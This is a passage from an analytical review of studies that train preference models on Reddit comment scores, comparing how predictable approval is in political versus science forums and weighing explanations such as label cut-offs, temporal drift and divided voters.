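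Kumar and colleagues avoided most of this problem by pairing comments within a thread and counting only pairs in which the later comment beat the earlier one by at least two to one. Their test of approval is the cleanest among the studies, but it also has weaknesses.

The two-to-one rule filters out luck only where comments get many votes. Suppose members like two comments equally, so each new upvote is equally likely to go to either. If the comments share six upvotes, one will have at least twice as many as the other 69% of the time. If they share sixty, this will happen about 1% of the time. Quiet forums therefore contribute more pairs decided by luck. Kumar and colleagues' science group includes small forums for particular trades and hobbies, and if those have fewer votes than the political forums, the real gap between politics and science could be wider than 2.7 points.

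They excluded pairs with very unequal lengths, which may also have hidden some of the gap. In a forum that expects detailed answers, this would remove some of the easiest choices, such as a choice between four sourced paragraphs and a single line.

Goyal and colleagues left out every comment between the 70th and 95th percentiles. (Their appendix describes the low group as the bottom 30%, but the cut-off of 0.70 printed beside it agrees with the main text.) This wide gap protects the labels from small chance differences in voting, but not from differences in exposure, because high and low comments can come from threads of very different sizes. Since most Reddit comments receive no votes, the low group must also contain many that nobody rated. The models may partly have learned to recognise comments that few people saw.

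The choice of cut-off has a large effect on the results. When Goyal and colleagues defined the high group as the top 10%, their best model, ModernBERT, had an AUROC of 0.70. This rose to 0.74 with the top 5% and 0.79 with the top 1%. The other three models they checked improved by similar amounts.

A simple calculation suggests that the wider separation between the groups explains nearly all of this rise. If the model's output and the comment's rank in its forum, both converted to a normal scale, have a correlation of 0.34, comparing the top 10%, 5% and 1% with everything below the 70th percentile should give AUROCs of about 0.71, 0.74 and 0.79. These are almost exactly what Goyal and colleagues found. The same correlation would give only about 61% accuracy on random pairs, very close to the 62% that Park and colleagues averaged when their models saw only the comment. The two studies' models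 may therefore be about equally good at judging text, even though their results look far apart.

The conversion also puts the conflicting results about politics on one scale and shows that both effects are small. ModernBERT's AUROC of 0.76 for politics corresponds to about 62% on random pairs, and its 0.72 for science to about 60%. In these units, politics was two points easier than science for Goyal and colleagues, but about half a point harder for Park and colleagues' text-only models.

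### Possible reasons for the reversed order

Goyal and colleagues' study differs from the others in several ways that could explain why politics came out ahead, and most of these have not been tested. One is the choice of forums, because a single unusual forum among the three political ones could account for the whole lead.

The extreme labels could also explain why politics comes out ahead of science. Goyal and colleagues tried different cut-offs to check whether the ranking of their models would change, but they report only an average over all fifteen forums, so their results don't show whether politics stays ahead as the high group widens. If a model's skill were the same across the whole range of scores, changing the cut-offs would raise or lower both topics' results together without changing their order. The labels could cause the reversal only if political comments were unusually easy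 to tell apart at the extremes and unusually hard in the middle. That could happen in a forum with divided voters, where most comments might finish with similar scores, in an order decided largely by chance, while the few that almost everyone likes stand out.

The age of the data is a less convincing explanation. All the other recent studies used mostly later comments than Goyal and colleagues did, but Weissburg, Kumar and Dhillon (2022), in *Judging a Book by Its Cover*, found the usual order in posts from 2017. They trained a model to pick the more popular of two post titles from the same subreddit, posted within 30 minutes of each other. The winner needed at least twice the loser's score and a lead of at least 20, which excludes most accidental wins.

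Their model was right 69.5% of the time in r/science, 65.2% in r/The_Donald (a forum for supporters of Donald Trump) and 64.2% in r/politics. It did worse in r/politics than in r/science even though it had almost thirty times as many pairs there. The order was less clear with their simplest baseline, which scored 63.7% in r/The_Donald, 62.0% in r/science and 61.2% in r/politics. Titles also differ from comments. Still, the result makes it unlikely that political approval was generally easier to predict in those years.

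Goyal and colleagues also didn't split their training and test data by date, because the nine months they covered seemed too short. Those months included the 2016 American presidential election. A model could have learned from the training comments which remarks about an event did well, and then been tested on similar remarks. This would probably help it more in politics than in science.

Two facts count against this as the main cause. GPT-4o was not trained on the benchmark and still did better on politics than on science. It may have read some of the threads in its general training data, but how the benchmark was split doesn't affect that. Kumar and colleagues also chose their test threads at random rather than by date, yet found politics harder. However, they kept whole threads out of training, which prevents the most direct kind of leak.

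Park and colleagues and Kumar and colleagues used only comments that respond directly to a post, while Goyal and colleagues also included replies to other comments. Replies deep in a thread have fewer readers and so probably finish with lower scores. They are often recognisable from their wording, because they quote or answer someone. A model could use this wording to identify many low-scoring comments without learning what members like. This shortcut would work best in political threads if they contain more long arguments between two people. Giving the small chat model Gemma the parent comment raised its AUROC from 0.66 to 0.71, so a comment's place in the conversation clearly matters, but Goyal and colleagues don't compare replies with direct responses.

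The choice of forums, the extreme labels and the inclusion of replies therefore seem more likely to explain the reversal than the period or the random split. These three factors could also have combined to produce it.

### A comparison that would separate the explanations

The easiest step would be for Goyal and colleagues to publish the AUROC for each forum and the cut-off results for each topic. The AUROCs would show whether a single forum, such as r/socialism, accounts for the lead. If the cut-off results show the lead shrinking steadily as the high group widens from 1% to 10%, the labels are probably the cause.

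A fuller study would apply all of the tests to the same forums and the same model. Researchers could take political and specialist forums from a Reddit archive, from periods around 2016 and 2022, and train a text-only model on each forum. They would build three test sets from the same held-out comments: random pairs, pairs within a thread, and pairs of top-scoring and low-scoring comments. If approval is easier to predict in political forums only on the third set, the labels explain the reversal. If Goyal and colleagues' three political forums are easy to predict on every test and the others are not, the choice of forums explains it. Repeating the analysis without replies, and then with the latest months held out for testing, would check the remaining explanations one at a time.

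The number of forums matters more than the number of comments. In Park and colleagues' results, accuracy varied by about four points from forum to forum. With that much variation, a study would need roughly 63 forums of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a true two-point difference. Kumar and colleagues' collection is just about large enough.

Such a study would also need to estimate each forum's accuracy ceiling. Researchers could record the scores of new comments every few minutes, as Stoddard did for articles, and check how often the early and later votes put two comments in the same order. A forum where they often disagree has a low ceiling, and a model's accuracy there should be judged against it. The estimate would be somewhat too high, because herding and ranking make later votes follow earlier ones.

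## Changing topics and events

Park and colleagues put fast-changing topics first among their explanations for the lower accuracy in political forums. These forums do follow the news, but news can affect a preference model in several ways, not all of which make approval harder to predict.

### Three kinds of drift

Drift is a change over time in what a forum discusses or in how its voters judge the same text. Suppose someone writes "Senator Hale is the only honest person in the party" in a forum for that party's supporters. Hale is popular, so 85 of 100 voters upvote the comment and it scores +70. In June, a newspaper publishes a recording of Hale promising a donor a favour. When someone posts the same sentence in July, only 30 of 100 voters upvote it and it scores −40.

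Here the voters' judgment has changed. If half of a text-only model's training votes come from before the recording and half from after it, the model will predict about +15, the average, which is badly wrong for both periods. If all of its training votes come from before June, it will still predict about +70 in July.

The recording also introduces new subjects. Members start to write about "the Hale tape" and the donor, and neither name appears in the training data of a model trained in May. The model may not recognise "just play the tape again" as an attack on Hale, even if members like attacks on dishonest politicians as much as before.

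Finally, different people may be voting. Suppose nobody changes their mind about Hale, but many of Hale's admirers leave for their own forum and critics arrive. If 85 admirers and 15 critics voted in May, and 30 admirers and 70 critics vote in July, the scores are again +70 and −40. Researchers who see only the scores can't tell whether voters changed their minds or different people voted.

A rough calculation shows how common such reversals would have to be to explain Kumar and colleagues' gap between science (66.1% accuracy) and politics (63.4%). Suppose political pairs are just as easy as science pairs, except that a share s of them reverse their order halfway through the period. A model without the date will get about half of the reversing pairs right, so its accuracy will be

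66.1 − 16.1s = 63.4, which gives s ≈ 0.17.

About one political pair in six would have to reverse, and more if the reversals came early or late in the period. This seems high, since many comments in political forums have nothing to do with recent events. The two comments in each pair also answer the same question, which often shows roughly when they were written.

### What a timestamp adds

If events often change what members of a political forum like, giving the model the time of posting should help more on political forums than on others. The table shows how much accuracy rose, in percentage points, when Park and colleagues added the time to a model that already had the comment and the post's title.

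| Topic | Mean gain | Smallest gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 7.7 | r/libertarian, 5.9 | r/democrats, 9.7 |
| Science | 7.8 | r/askscience, 6.8 | r/asksciencediscussion and r/shittyaskscience, 8.3 |
| Finance | 5.5 | r/wallstreetbetsnew, 3.3 | r/stocks, 7.2 |
| Gender | 11.1 | r/askmen and r/asktransgender, 9.4 | r/askwomen, 14.5 |

The gains in politics and science are almost identical. With three forums in each group, the difference between them has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so a true difference of two points either way is possible. But the other topics don't fit the news explanation either. Traders on r/stocks and r/wallstreetbets have good reason to follow the news, yet finance gained least. The forum that gained most was r/askwomen, where people ask women about their lives and opinions.

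One reason is that a timestamp contains information about a forum's size. *When Words Divide* (2026), a study of partisan subreddits that date from 2008, found relatively little text in the early years and steadily more later. More readers usually means more votes. Suppose a forum grows while its members' tastes stay the same, and a typical comment scores 4 in one year and 12 in a later year. Suppose also that the base-10 logarithm of the scores has a standard deviation of 0.5 in each year. A model that always picks the later comment will then be right about 75% of the time on pairs that span the two years. If half of all test pairs do so, the date alone raises accuracy from 50% to about 62%.

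The hour of posting also matters, because a comment posted while most members are asleep has fewer early readers. A model that can also infer when the original post went up can estimate whether the comment came early or late in the thread. *KARMA* (2026), which trains a reward model on Reddit scores, notes that an earlier model of comment popularity relied heavily on timestamps and users' posting histories, even within a single subreddit.

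Dates may also reflect patterns that repeat every year. In *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models* (2023), models trained on a single month of news did relatively well on the same month in other years. A forum could have similar seasons, such as exam time in a science forum or party conferences in a political one.

The timestamp gains are therefore weak evidence about the effect of news, and they neither show nor rule out that political forums change faster. A date helps with the Hale comment only if the training data include enough votes from after the recording, and even then a small model might not learn the connection. A better test would compare comments from the same thread, where the forum's growth can't help the model, and check whether the date still improves predictions in politics.

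### Norms before and after the 2020 election

Park and colleagues also measured change in norms more directly. They used the Return Potential Model, which Jackson proposed in 1966 to describe how a group reacts to different amounts of a behaviour. The model is a curve showing how much approval a person can expect at each point on a scale, such as one from very rude to very polite. A forum that tolerates mild rudeness but punishes insults would have a curve that is fairly flat in the middle and drops steeply at the rude end.

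To draw these curves, they had Llama 3 rewrite real comments at five levels of a trait such as politeness or humour, much as Li and colleagues did later. Their preference model then predicted how well each version would do in a given forum. They divided each trait into equal ranges and calculated two quantities for the n comments in each range, where Ψ(a) is the predicted approval of comment a:

norm intensity: NI = (1/n) × Σ Ψ(a)

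crystallization: CR = n / Σ (Ψ(a) − NI)²

Norm intensity is the average approval. Crystallization is 1 divided by the variance in approval, so it is high when the approvals are close together. Suppose four polite comments have predicted approvals of 0.8, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.2. Their norm intensity is 1.0 and their variance is 0.02, so their crystallization is 50. Four other comments with predicted approvals of 0.2, 0.2, 1.6 and 2.0 also have a norm intensity of 1.0, but their crystallization is only about 1.5.

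In Jackson's theory, crystallization is how much members agree about a norm. The formula here compares predictions for different comments rather than different people's votes on the same comment, so it doesn't quite measure that agreement. If members all agreed that one polite comment is excellent and another is dull, the formula would still give low crystallization.

For each trait, Park and colleagues then used the two quantities to predict change, which they defined as norm intensity in 2019–2020 minus norm intensity in 2021–2023. Their main finding was that norms with high intensity and low crystallization shifted most. They took this as support for Jackson's view that strong opinions without agreement lead to conflict and then to change. The table gives R², the share of the variation in change that each regression explains.

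| Trait | Intensity alone | Intensity and crystallization |
|---|---|---|
| Humour | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Politeness | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Formality | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Sarcasm | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Supportiveness | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Verbosity | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Both quantities were statistically significant predictors, but together they explained at most 28% of the variation. Crystallization added 0.06 for politeness and supportiveness and almost nothing for the other four traits.

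The effect of intensity may also be partly an artefact. Because the later value is subtracted from the earlier one, a positive coefficient means approval fell most where it had started highest. Random error alone would produce some of this pattern, since an estimate that is too high by chance in the first period will probably be lower in the second. The regressions also give no separate results for political forums, so they can't show whether norms changed more there than in science forums.

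Park and colleagues calculated norm intensity for each half-year and found that approval of humour and supportiveness rose steeply in both r/democrats and r/republican in the second half of 2020, when the American presidential election took place, then declined until 2023. The two forums changed in very similar ways even though one party won the presidency and the other lost. Part of the rise may come from larger audiences during the campaign, because the formula for norm intensity uses predicted scores, and a busier forum has higher scores.

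The election had much less effect in r/libertarian, although approval of supportive comments rose there over the whole period. This fits the timestamp gains, which were larger in the two party forums. But it fits poorly with the claim that events make politics hard to predict, because r/libertarian reacted least to the largest political event of the period and was also the hardest of the three forums to model.

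Non-political forums had upheavals too. In 2021, members who disliked the tone of r/wallstreetbets founded r/wallstreetbetsnew. The new forum came to favour supportive comments over jokes, while the old one shifted towards jokes and away from supportive comments.

### Accuracy on later votes

All of these results come from models trained and tested on data from the same period. The most direct test of drift is to train a model on data from one period and test it on data from a later one. Li and colleagues did this by training models on votes from 2022 and testing them on comments from January 2023.

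The accuracy of the model without time data fell from 80.9% to 56.2%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. A similar model with time data fell from 83.7% to 68.0%, and the best model, which also used time data, fell from 84.9% to 69.3%. The model without time data kept about a fifth of its advantage over guessing, while the best model kept a little over half.

A fall of almost 25 points seems too large to come from a change of taste within a few weeks. One possible reason is that Li and colleagues used a Reddit archive collected in January 2023, so comments from that month may have had little time to gather votes before the archive recorded their scores. They also describe the later test sets as covering "different domains", which may mean that the forums changed along with the date. Either problem would lower accuracy without any drift.

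A model trained on 2022 votes can't have learned which January 2023 events would matter to voters, but adding time data still improved accuracy by 11.8 points on the later comments, compared with 2.8 points on comments from 2022. The model must have learned patterns that carry over from one year to the next. The most obvious candidates are the hour of posting and the age of the thread.

Li and colleagues report these results only as averages, with no breakdown by type of community. Their test therefore can't show whether accuracy falls faster in political forums than in specialist ones.

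The closest substitute comes from other language tasks. In *Time Waits for No One!*, Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on data from one period at a time and tested every version on the same data from earlier or later periods. They measured performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. For each step in time between training and testing, models lost 7.72 points when identifying an American politician's party from a tweet, 0.67 on a task with scientific papers and 0.26 when predicting the star rating of a Yelp review. A step was one year for the tweets but several years for the papers, so the difference between those two tasks is even larger per year.

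Guessing a politician's party is related to predicting approval, because in a forum for one political side, a model can do well by recognising which side a comment takes. This skill evidently goes out of date quickly, though part of the drop in accuracy comes from the changing balance of parties in the data rather than from changes in language. In 2015, the data contained more than twice as many Republican tweets as Democratic ones, and by 2020 the ratio had reversed, so a model trained on the early tweets would guess "Republican" too often.

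The type of task matters as well as the subject. Models identifying the publisher of a news article lost 5.46 points per step, but those identifying an article's main angle lost only 0.98. Luu and colleagues did not try to separate changes in language from changes in the relationship between a text and its correct label, which they say is difficult. We therefore can't tell from their results which kind of drift made the party task so much harder.

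Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Gap*, studied language alone. They trained one model on text up to September 2017 and another on the same amount of text that included 2018 and 2019, then tested both on documents from those two years. The older model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next word, was 6.3% higher on one collection of news, 16.0% higher on another and 7.9% higher on scientific abstracts, so the effect was not limited to news. On news, models lost accuracy faster on politics and sport than on lifestyle topics, and they did badly on political names that had recently become prominent, such as Bolsonaro and Pompeo.

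New names are less of a problem if the model has just read them. For words that were new or had suddenly become common, perplexity was about 695 at the first appearance in a document but 76 at the second, provided the first was still within the model's memory. Reading a post's title could help a preference model in a similar way, since a title about "the Hale tape" introduces the name before the comment uses it. Adding the title raised Park and colleagues' mean accuracy by about 3.0 points in politics, 3.8 in science, 3.6 in finance and 7.7 in the gender forums. If new subjects were the main difficulty in politics, the gain should have been largest there.

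These studies make it likely that a model of political approval goes out of date faster than a model of scientific approval. That is a problem for anyone using the model a year later, but it doesn't explain low accuracy when the training and test comments come from the same period.

### New voters and short-lived forums

Elections also bring new people into political forums. Waller and Anderson (2021), in *Quantifying social organization and political polarization in online platforms*, analysed 5.1 billion Reddit comments from 2005 to 2018. They placed about 10,000 subreddits on a left–right scale based on who commented in them, without using the text of the comments. The share of Reddit's political activity in far-left and far-right communities rose from 2.8% in January 2015 to 24.8% in November 2016, when Donald Trump won the presidency.

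Few individual users moved far towards an extreme. Before 2016, between 1.9% and 3.3% of users moved at least one standard deviation in that direction over twelve months, and the share peaked at 11.3% in November 2016. People who first took part in political communities in 2016 accounted for 38% of that year's political activity but more than half of the rise in polarisation. The rise was 2.17 times as large as it would have been if these newcomers had matched the 2015 average.

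This is good evidence that the membership of political Reddit changed, but it doesn't show that approval became harder to predict in any one forum. Waller and Anderson gave each subreddit a single position for the whole period, so they couldn't detect changes within a subreddit. They also counted comments rather than votes. If most newcomers joined forums that already agreed with them, such as r/The_Donald, the voters in each forum may have stayed much the same or even become more alike.

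The benchmark by Goyal and colleagues covers almost exactly the period of this upheaval. Splitting the data at random doesn't help a model that reads only the text when approval reverses in the middle of the period. If many comments had been affected by a reversal like the one for the comment about Senator Hale, accuracy should have been lower in politics, but politics was the easiest topic. This evidence is weaker than it looks because one of the three political forums was r/CanadaPolitics, where an American election probably matters less.

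Figures for r/politics, one of Reddit's largest political forums, also suggest high turnover. According to *Quantifying opinion homophily in online social networks* (2026), more than a million people took part between May 2018 and April 2020, but only 100,000 to 300,000 did so in a typical month. Specialist forums may have just as much turnover, since someone with a single question about black holes has little reason to return to r/askscience. Without the same figures for both kinds of forum, we can't tell whether political forums have unusually high turnover.

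A core of committed members can also keep a forum stable while others come and go. In *Brexit Means Brexit*, Rizoiu, Khuu and colleagues (2026) followed opinion in r/Brexit through 27 political periods between 2015 and 2021. They concluded that the forum's partisan core had become entrenched because people chose where to take part, and that contact with the other side had not softened it. Their data cover what people posted rather than how they voted, but suggest that opinion on a long-running issue can stay stable through a great deal of news, whereas a single politician's reputation can collapse in a day.

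Some forums disappear before their norms can drift. Many that support a party or candidate open around an election and close soon afterwards. A model trained only on such a forum's votes may have no community left to serve a year later, while r/AskHistorians members will probably still want long answers with sources.

### Drift in other preference data

People can also change their answers when nothing has happened. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked more than 400 people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each person completed three to five sessions of 60 choices over up to two weeks, and six scenarios appeared twice in every session. On average, participants departed from their usual answer to a repeated scenario 6% to 20% of the time, and they did so more often when the choice was difficult.

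This instability affected the models trained on the answers. Keswani and colleagues grouped participants by how consistent their answers were and how much a model of their choices changed between sessions. When each person had their own model, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. For three of the four sessions used to train models, the least stable group's errors also increased with time since training.

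Reddit's voters may be just as inconsistent, but the scores can't show it because each person has only one vote per comment. Some apparent drift in a forum may therefore be ordinary indecision. A reward model should reflect members' new opinion if they have reconsidered Senator Hale, but not answers that changed because people were tired. Keswani and colleagues point out that choices alone are often not enough to tell these cases apart, because they don't include people's reasons.

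If preferences really have changed, old training data can do harm. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes work that gives older preference data exponentially less weight. If a vote's weight halves every six months, for example, a vote from two years ago counts one-sixteenth as much as a vote from today. The work proves a limit on how far a model trained this way can fall behind changing preferences, and finds that standard direct preference optimisation gets worse as preferences drift.

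Preferences rarely all change together. The Hale recording reverses the reception of comments about one senator, but members may still like clear writing and dislike insults as much as before. Giving less weight to every old vote discards evidence about those stable tastes. *PEARL* (2026) studies partial drift in simulations where only some users change their preferences. In one experiment, 75% of the simulated users changed over three rounds of training and then settled. Every method lost accuracy or reward at first, but one that kept trying options it was unsure about was 3.6 points ahead of a simpler method by the tenth round.

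Political preferences may also return to an earlier state, as the rise and fall in approval of humour around the 2020 election suggests. With a half-life of six months, votes from one presidential election would keep only 1/256 of their weight by the next, when they might be useful again.

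## Disagreement among voters in one forum

People who vote in the same forum at the same time may want different things. Park and colleagues attribute the low accuracy in their political subreddits partly to a "diverse ideological landscape". Scores don't show this disagreement, but a simple model with two camps of voters gives an idea of how much it could matter.

### What a net score hides

A comment with 50 upvotes and 50 downvotes has a score of 0, and so does a comment that nobody has voted on, if we leave aside the upvote that every comment starts with. A preference model trained on scores therefore cannot distinguish a comment that divided a hundred readers from one that may have had no readers. In Pew Research Center's *Seven-in-Ten Reddit Users Get News on the Site* (2016), 5% of all comments had a score of zero, which could mean either no votes or an even split.

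For posts, Reddit also publishes an estimate of the percentage of votes that were upvotes, which *Something's Brewing! Early Prediction of Controversy-causing Posts from Discussion Features* uses to find posts that split a community. If S is the score and u is the share of upvotes, the number of votes is

n = S / (2u − 1)

A post with a score of 40 and 60% upvotes must have had about 200 votes, 120 up and 80 down. This calculation is least reliable when voters are most evenly split. A score of 10 implies 500 votes if 51% were upvotes but only 250 if 52% were, and the published score contains random noise.

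Even the percentage of upvotes can miss disagreement. *Linguistic Characterization of Divisive Topics Online* (2021), which covers abortion, climate change and gun control, uses this percentage to measure how contentious a post is, but warns that under Reddit's etiquette users should not "downvote an otherwise acceptable post because you do not personally like it". Only some users follow this advice, but those who do won't vote on a post they disagree with, so a post that half its readers resent could still have 100% upvotes.

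### A forum with two camps

Suppose a forum's voters belong to camp A or camp B. Members of camp A upvote a pro-A comment 90% of the time and a pro-B comment 10% of the time, and downvote otherwise. Members of camp B do the reverse. If s is camp A's share of the voters in a thread, the expected shares of upvotes are

pro-A comment: 0.9s + 0.1(1 − s) = 0.1 + 0.8s

pro-B comment: 0.1s + 0.9(1 − s) = 0.9 − 0.8s

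The pro-A comment is ahead whenever s is above one half. The table gives the expected scores when each comment has 100 votes.

| Camp A's share of voters | Pro-A comment | Pro-B comment |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | −24 | +24 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | +16 | −16 |
| 75% | +40 | −40 |
| 80% | +48 | −48 |
| 95% | +72 | −72 |

Now suppose that camp A's share is spread evenly between 35% and 75% across threads, perhaps because different subjects attract different people. Of the 40 percentage points in that range, 25 are above 50%, so the pro-A comment wins in 62.5% of threads. A model that sees only the comments' text does best by always picking the pro-A comment, so its accuracy ceiling on these pairs is 62.5%.

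More votes won't raise this ceiling on accuracy, unlike the one caused by having few votes. The best possible accuracy is about 62% with 20 votes on each comment and 62.5% with a million. To exceed it, the model would need information about who was voting. A post's title might provide some, if it shows which camp the subject would attract, but titles improved Park and colleagues' models no more in politics than in science.

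If camp A's share stays between 80% and 95%, the pro-A comment is always expected to win, and it would finish ahead more than 99% of the time even with 20 votes per comment. When comments from opposite sides compete, the winner should therefore be hard to predict in a mixed forum and easy to predict in a one-sided one.

One-sided forums have few pairs with one comment from each camp, though. If 3% of a forum's comments come from the other side, only about 6% of random pairs are mixed in this way. A model that got all the mixed pairs right and matched the accuracy of Kumar and colleagues' model on science (66.1%) for the rest would reach about 68%. The two-camp model thus predicts a small advantage for one-sided forums over specialist ones, which is compatible with the fairly low accuracy that Li and colleagues found on r/Conservative.

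### How large the effect could be

The loss in a mixed forum also depends on how many pairs contain one comment from each side. Rajadesingan, Budak and Resnick (2021) provide a way to estimate this in *Political Discussion is Abundant in Non-political Subreddits (and Less Toxic)*. They trained a classifier to tell comments in political subreddits from comments elsewhere, then had three people judge whether each of 10,000 comments was political, and used those judgments to correct the classifier's errors. Their figures imply that about two-thirds of the comments in overtly political subreddits are political. If those political comments were split evenly between two sides, about 22% of random pairs would contain one comment from each side.

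Suppose a model is 66.1% accurate on all pairs except the opposed ones. If camp A's share varies evenly between 30% and 70%, so that neither side has an overall majority, the highest possible accuracy on opposed pairs is 50%, and accuracy across the forum falls by about 3.5 points. If the share varies between 35% and 75%, the maximum is 62.5% and the fall is only 0.8 points. These figures assume that the model always correctly identifies which side a comment takes. If it swaps the sides in one pair out of five, its accuracy on opposed pairs in the second case is 57.5% and the fall is nearly 2 points.

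Kumar and colleagues found a gap of 2.7 points between politics and science, so two camps of voters could produce an effect of about that size. But these estimates are on the high side, because many political comments take neither side and many of the 63 political forums in that study probably had a clear majority. Divided voters are therefore more likely to explain part of the gap than all of it.

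The 90% and 10% in the model also describe very partisan voters. In a milder forum, people might upvote their own side 60% of the time and the other side 50% of the time. The order of two equally good comments still reverses when camp A's share crosses one half, so the ceiling is the same, but differences in quality matter much more. If the pro-B comment is funnier, and this makes everyone six percentage points more likely to upvote it, it wins in the milder forum at every camp A share from 35% to 75%. A preference model that can identify the funnier comment can predict this. In the very partisan forum, the same comment wins in only about 47% of threads. Mixed membership is therefore a serious obstacle only if people vote mainly by side.

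Opposed political camps interact on Reddit. *No Echo in the Chambers of Political Interactions on Reddit* (2021) labelled users by the candidate they supported in the 2016 presidential election and mapped who replied to whom. Researchers could use similar labels to test the two-camp model by checking whether pro-A comments win more often in threads with more commenters from camp A. Commenters don't perfectly represent voters, but the effect should still be visible if the mix of camps matters as much as the model suggests.

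### Downvotes in political forums

Pew Research Center's data on comments that named a presidential candidate offer a rough check on which forums are one-sided. In forums for a single candidate, 3% of these comments had a negative score, compared with 11% in general political forums and 5% across Reddit as a whole. We would expect this if most people in a candidate's forum support that candidate. But Pew points out that moderators may have banned critics or removed their comments before anyone could downvote them.

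More surprisingly, party forums had the same share of negative scores as forums for general debate, 11%. A party's forum may well be divided during a primary campaign, when members support rival candidates. Two of the three political forums that Park and colleagues modelled, r/democrats and r/republican, are party forums. Pew's figure suggests that such forums can have as much open disapproval as mixed ones, even though each is named for a single party.

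Even 11% is far below what the two-camp model predicts. If camp A's share varies between 35% and 75% and both camps write the same number of comments, half the partisan comments should score below zero. To get 11%, only about 22% of the comments could be partisan, assuming the rest never scored below zero. That seems too low for comments that all name a presidential candidate. It is more likely that people vote less strictly by camp than the model assumes, or that they ignore comments from the other camp instead of downvoting them.

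A forum is no easier to predict if readers move on from comments they would otherwise have downvoted. In a thread with 60 readers from camp A and 40 from camp B, a pro-A comment might then score +58 and a pro-B comment +42. Reversing the camp sizes would swap the scores. Neither comment has a negative score, but their order still depends on who is present. A low rate of downvoted comments is therefore weak evidence that a forum's approval is predictable.

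Moderators can also hide the downvote button. Papakyriakopoulos, Engelmann and Winecoff (2023), in *Upvotes?*, collected 155 million comments posted in 55 political subreddits between 2010 and 2018. Moderators of nine of these subreddits hid one or both voting buttons. In seven, including r/Conservative, r/politics and r/ukpolitics, they hid the downvote button first, and in six of these they later hid the upvote button too. Moderators of the other two, r/vegan and r/unpopularopinion, hid both at once.

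Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues relate the moderators' changes to users who voted on whether they liked a comment instead of whether it belonged in the forum. In r/exmuslim, for example, moderators switched off downvotes because people were abusing them. Moderators of other forums wanted to give their members a safe space. These reasons support the assumption that many political votes express agreement, though the forums that made these changes may have had unusually bad problems.

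The study measured how people argued. Two people labelled 4,500 comments for features such as factual support, emotional language and "we versus them" rhetoric, and a language model trained on those labels classified the rest. Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues then compared forums that hid one or both vote buttons with similar forums that kept both. Hiding downvotes was associated with more reasoned discussion and less demagogic rhetoric, while hiding all votes was associated with the opposite. In r/politics, unsupported arguments fell from 11% to 9% of comments after the downvote button was hidden. The study did not test whether scores became easier to predict. They could have become harder to predict, because a score without downvotes doesn't show how many people objected to a comment.

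Disagreement can also disappear because one side stops taking part. *Understanding Online Discussion Across Difference* (2024), a study of arguments about guns on Reddit, warns that downvotes can start a "spiral of silence", in which people who expect disapproval stay silent and their view looks even less popular. This may affect votes as well as comments, even though votes are anonymous. In *Mapping the Spiral of Silence* (2025), people's average rating of how likely they were to upvote a view was 5.63 when the view fitted the prevailing opinion and 4.93 when it clashed with it.

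If some of a minority camp don't vote, the voters are more one-sided than the membership. Suppose 55% of a forum's members belong to camp A and a quarter of camp B doesn't vote. Camp A then makes up about 62% of the voters, so it has the majority in more threads. This makes approval easier to predict, but the scores represent the members less well.

### Accuracy in mixed forums

Goyal and colleagues' results seem to contradict the two-camp model. Approval was easiest to predict in politics, even though two of the three political forums, r/PoliticalDiscussion and r/CanadaPolitics, are open to general debate. If voters in those two forums are divided, the model implies that approval there should have been hard to predict.

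The labels Goyal and colleagues used may explain this. In a mixed forum, a partisan comment scores only +40 per 100 votes even when its own side makes up 75% of the voters. A comment that 80% of each side like scores +60 whichever side dominates the thread. The top 5% of comments, which were labelled "high", should therefore include many that both sides like, and a model can learn to recognise those from their wording. Most of the comments whose ranking depends on who was present would rank lower and either count as "low" or drop out of the data. A model could do much worse on the same forums if it were tested on pairs of partisan comments from the same threads.

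Park and colleagues' results fit the model slightly better. Among the political forums, their comment-only models did best on r/republican and worst on r/libertarian. A forum named after an ideology may attract more opponents and rival factions than one for a party's supporters. But nobody has measured how mixed these forums are, and accuracy on r/republican was almost as high as on r/askscience.

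Park and colleagues also found that political forums rewarded an approved tone less than other forums did. For each trait, they added up the predicted approval along the scale and subtracted the predicted disapproval. The result was positive everywhere but much smaller in the political forums than in the gender forums. Divided voters could cause this, since downvotes from one camp cancel upvotes from the other. Park and colleagues instead suggest that the cause is the political forums' rules against disproportionate upvoting. A smaller audience could also produce smaller rewards.

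### Agreement about tone

Park and colleagues' study contains one direct measurement of whether people agree about comments. To check their models of tone, they showed 450 pairs of comments, drawn from the four topics, to three graduate students who knew the forums. The students decided which comment in each pair rated higher on each of five qualities: formality, supportiveness, sarcasm, politeness and humour.

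They report agreement as Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the proportion of cases in which two annotators agree, and Pₑ is the proportion expected if they answered at random with the same overall frequencies. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If there are two equally common answers, Pₑ is 0.5, so a kappa of 0.48 means that two annotators agree on 74% of pairs, and 0.72 means they agree on 86%.

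| Topic | Mean kappa over five traits | Lowest | Highest | Model accuracy, comment only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 60.5% |
| Finance | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 63.9% |
| Gender | 0.63 | 0.41 | 0.77 | 60.0% |
| Science | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 61.2% |

Across the four topics, there is no sign that approval is more predictable where people agree more about tone. Agreement was lower in politics than in science, which seems to support the idea that people read political comments in more varied ways. But it was just as low in finance, where preference models given only the comment predicted approval best.

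The choice of forums probably raised the figure for science. The pairs came from various subreddits within a topic, and the science group includes both r/askscience, where comments are mostly serious, and r/shittyaskscience, where they are mostly sarcastic. Annotators can easily tell which comment is funnier when a pair has one from each. The politics group had no parody forum to make the choice this easy.

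The students judged tone rather than approval. Two people can agree that a comment is sarcastic but vote in opposite ways because one of them is its target, or disagree about whether it is sarcastic and both upvote it. To measure disagreement about approval, researchers would need to ask several members of the same forum whether they would upvote the same comment.

### Whether specialist forums share a standard

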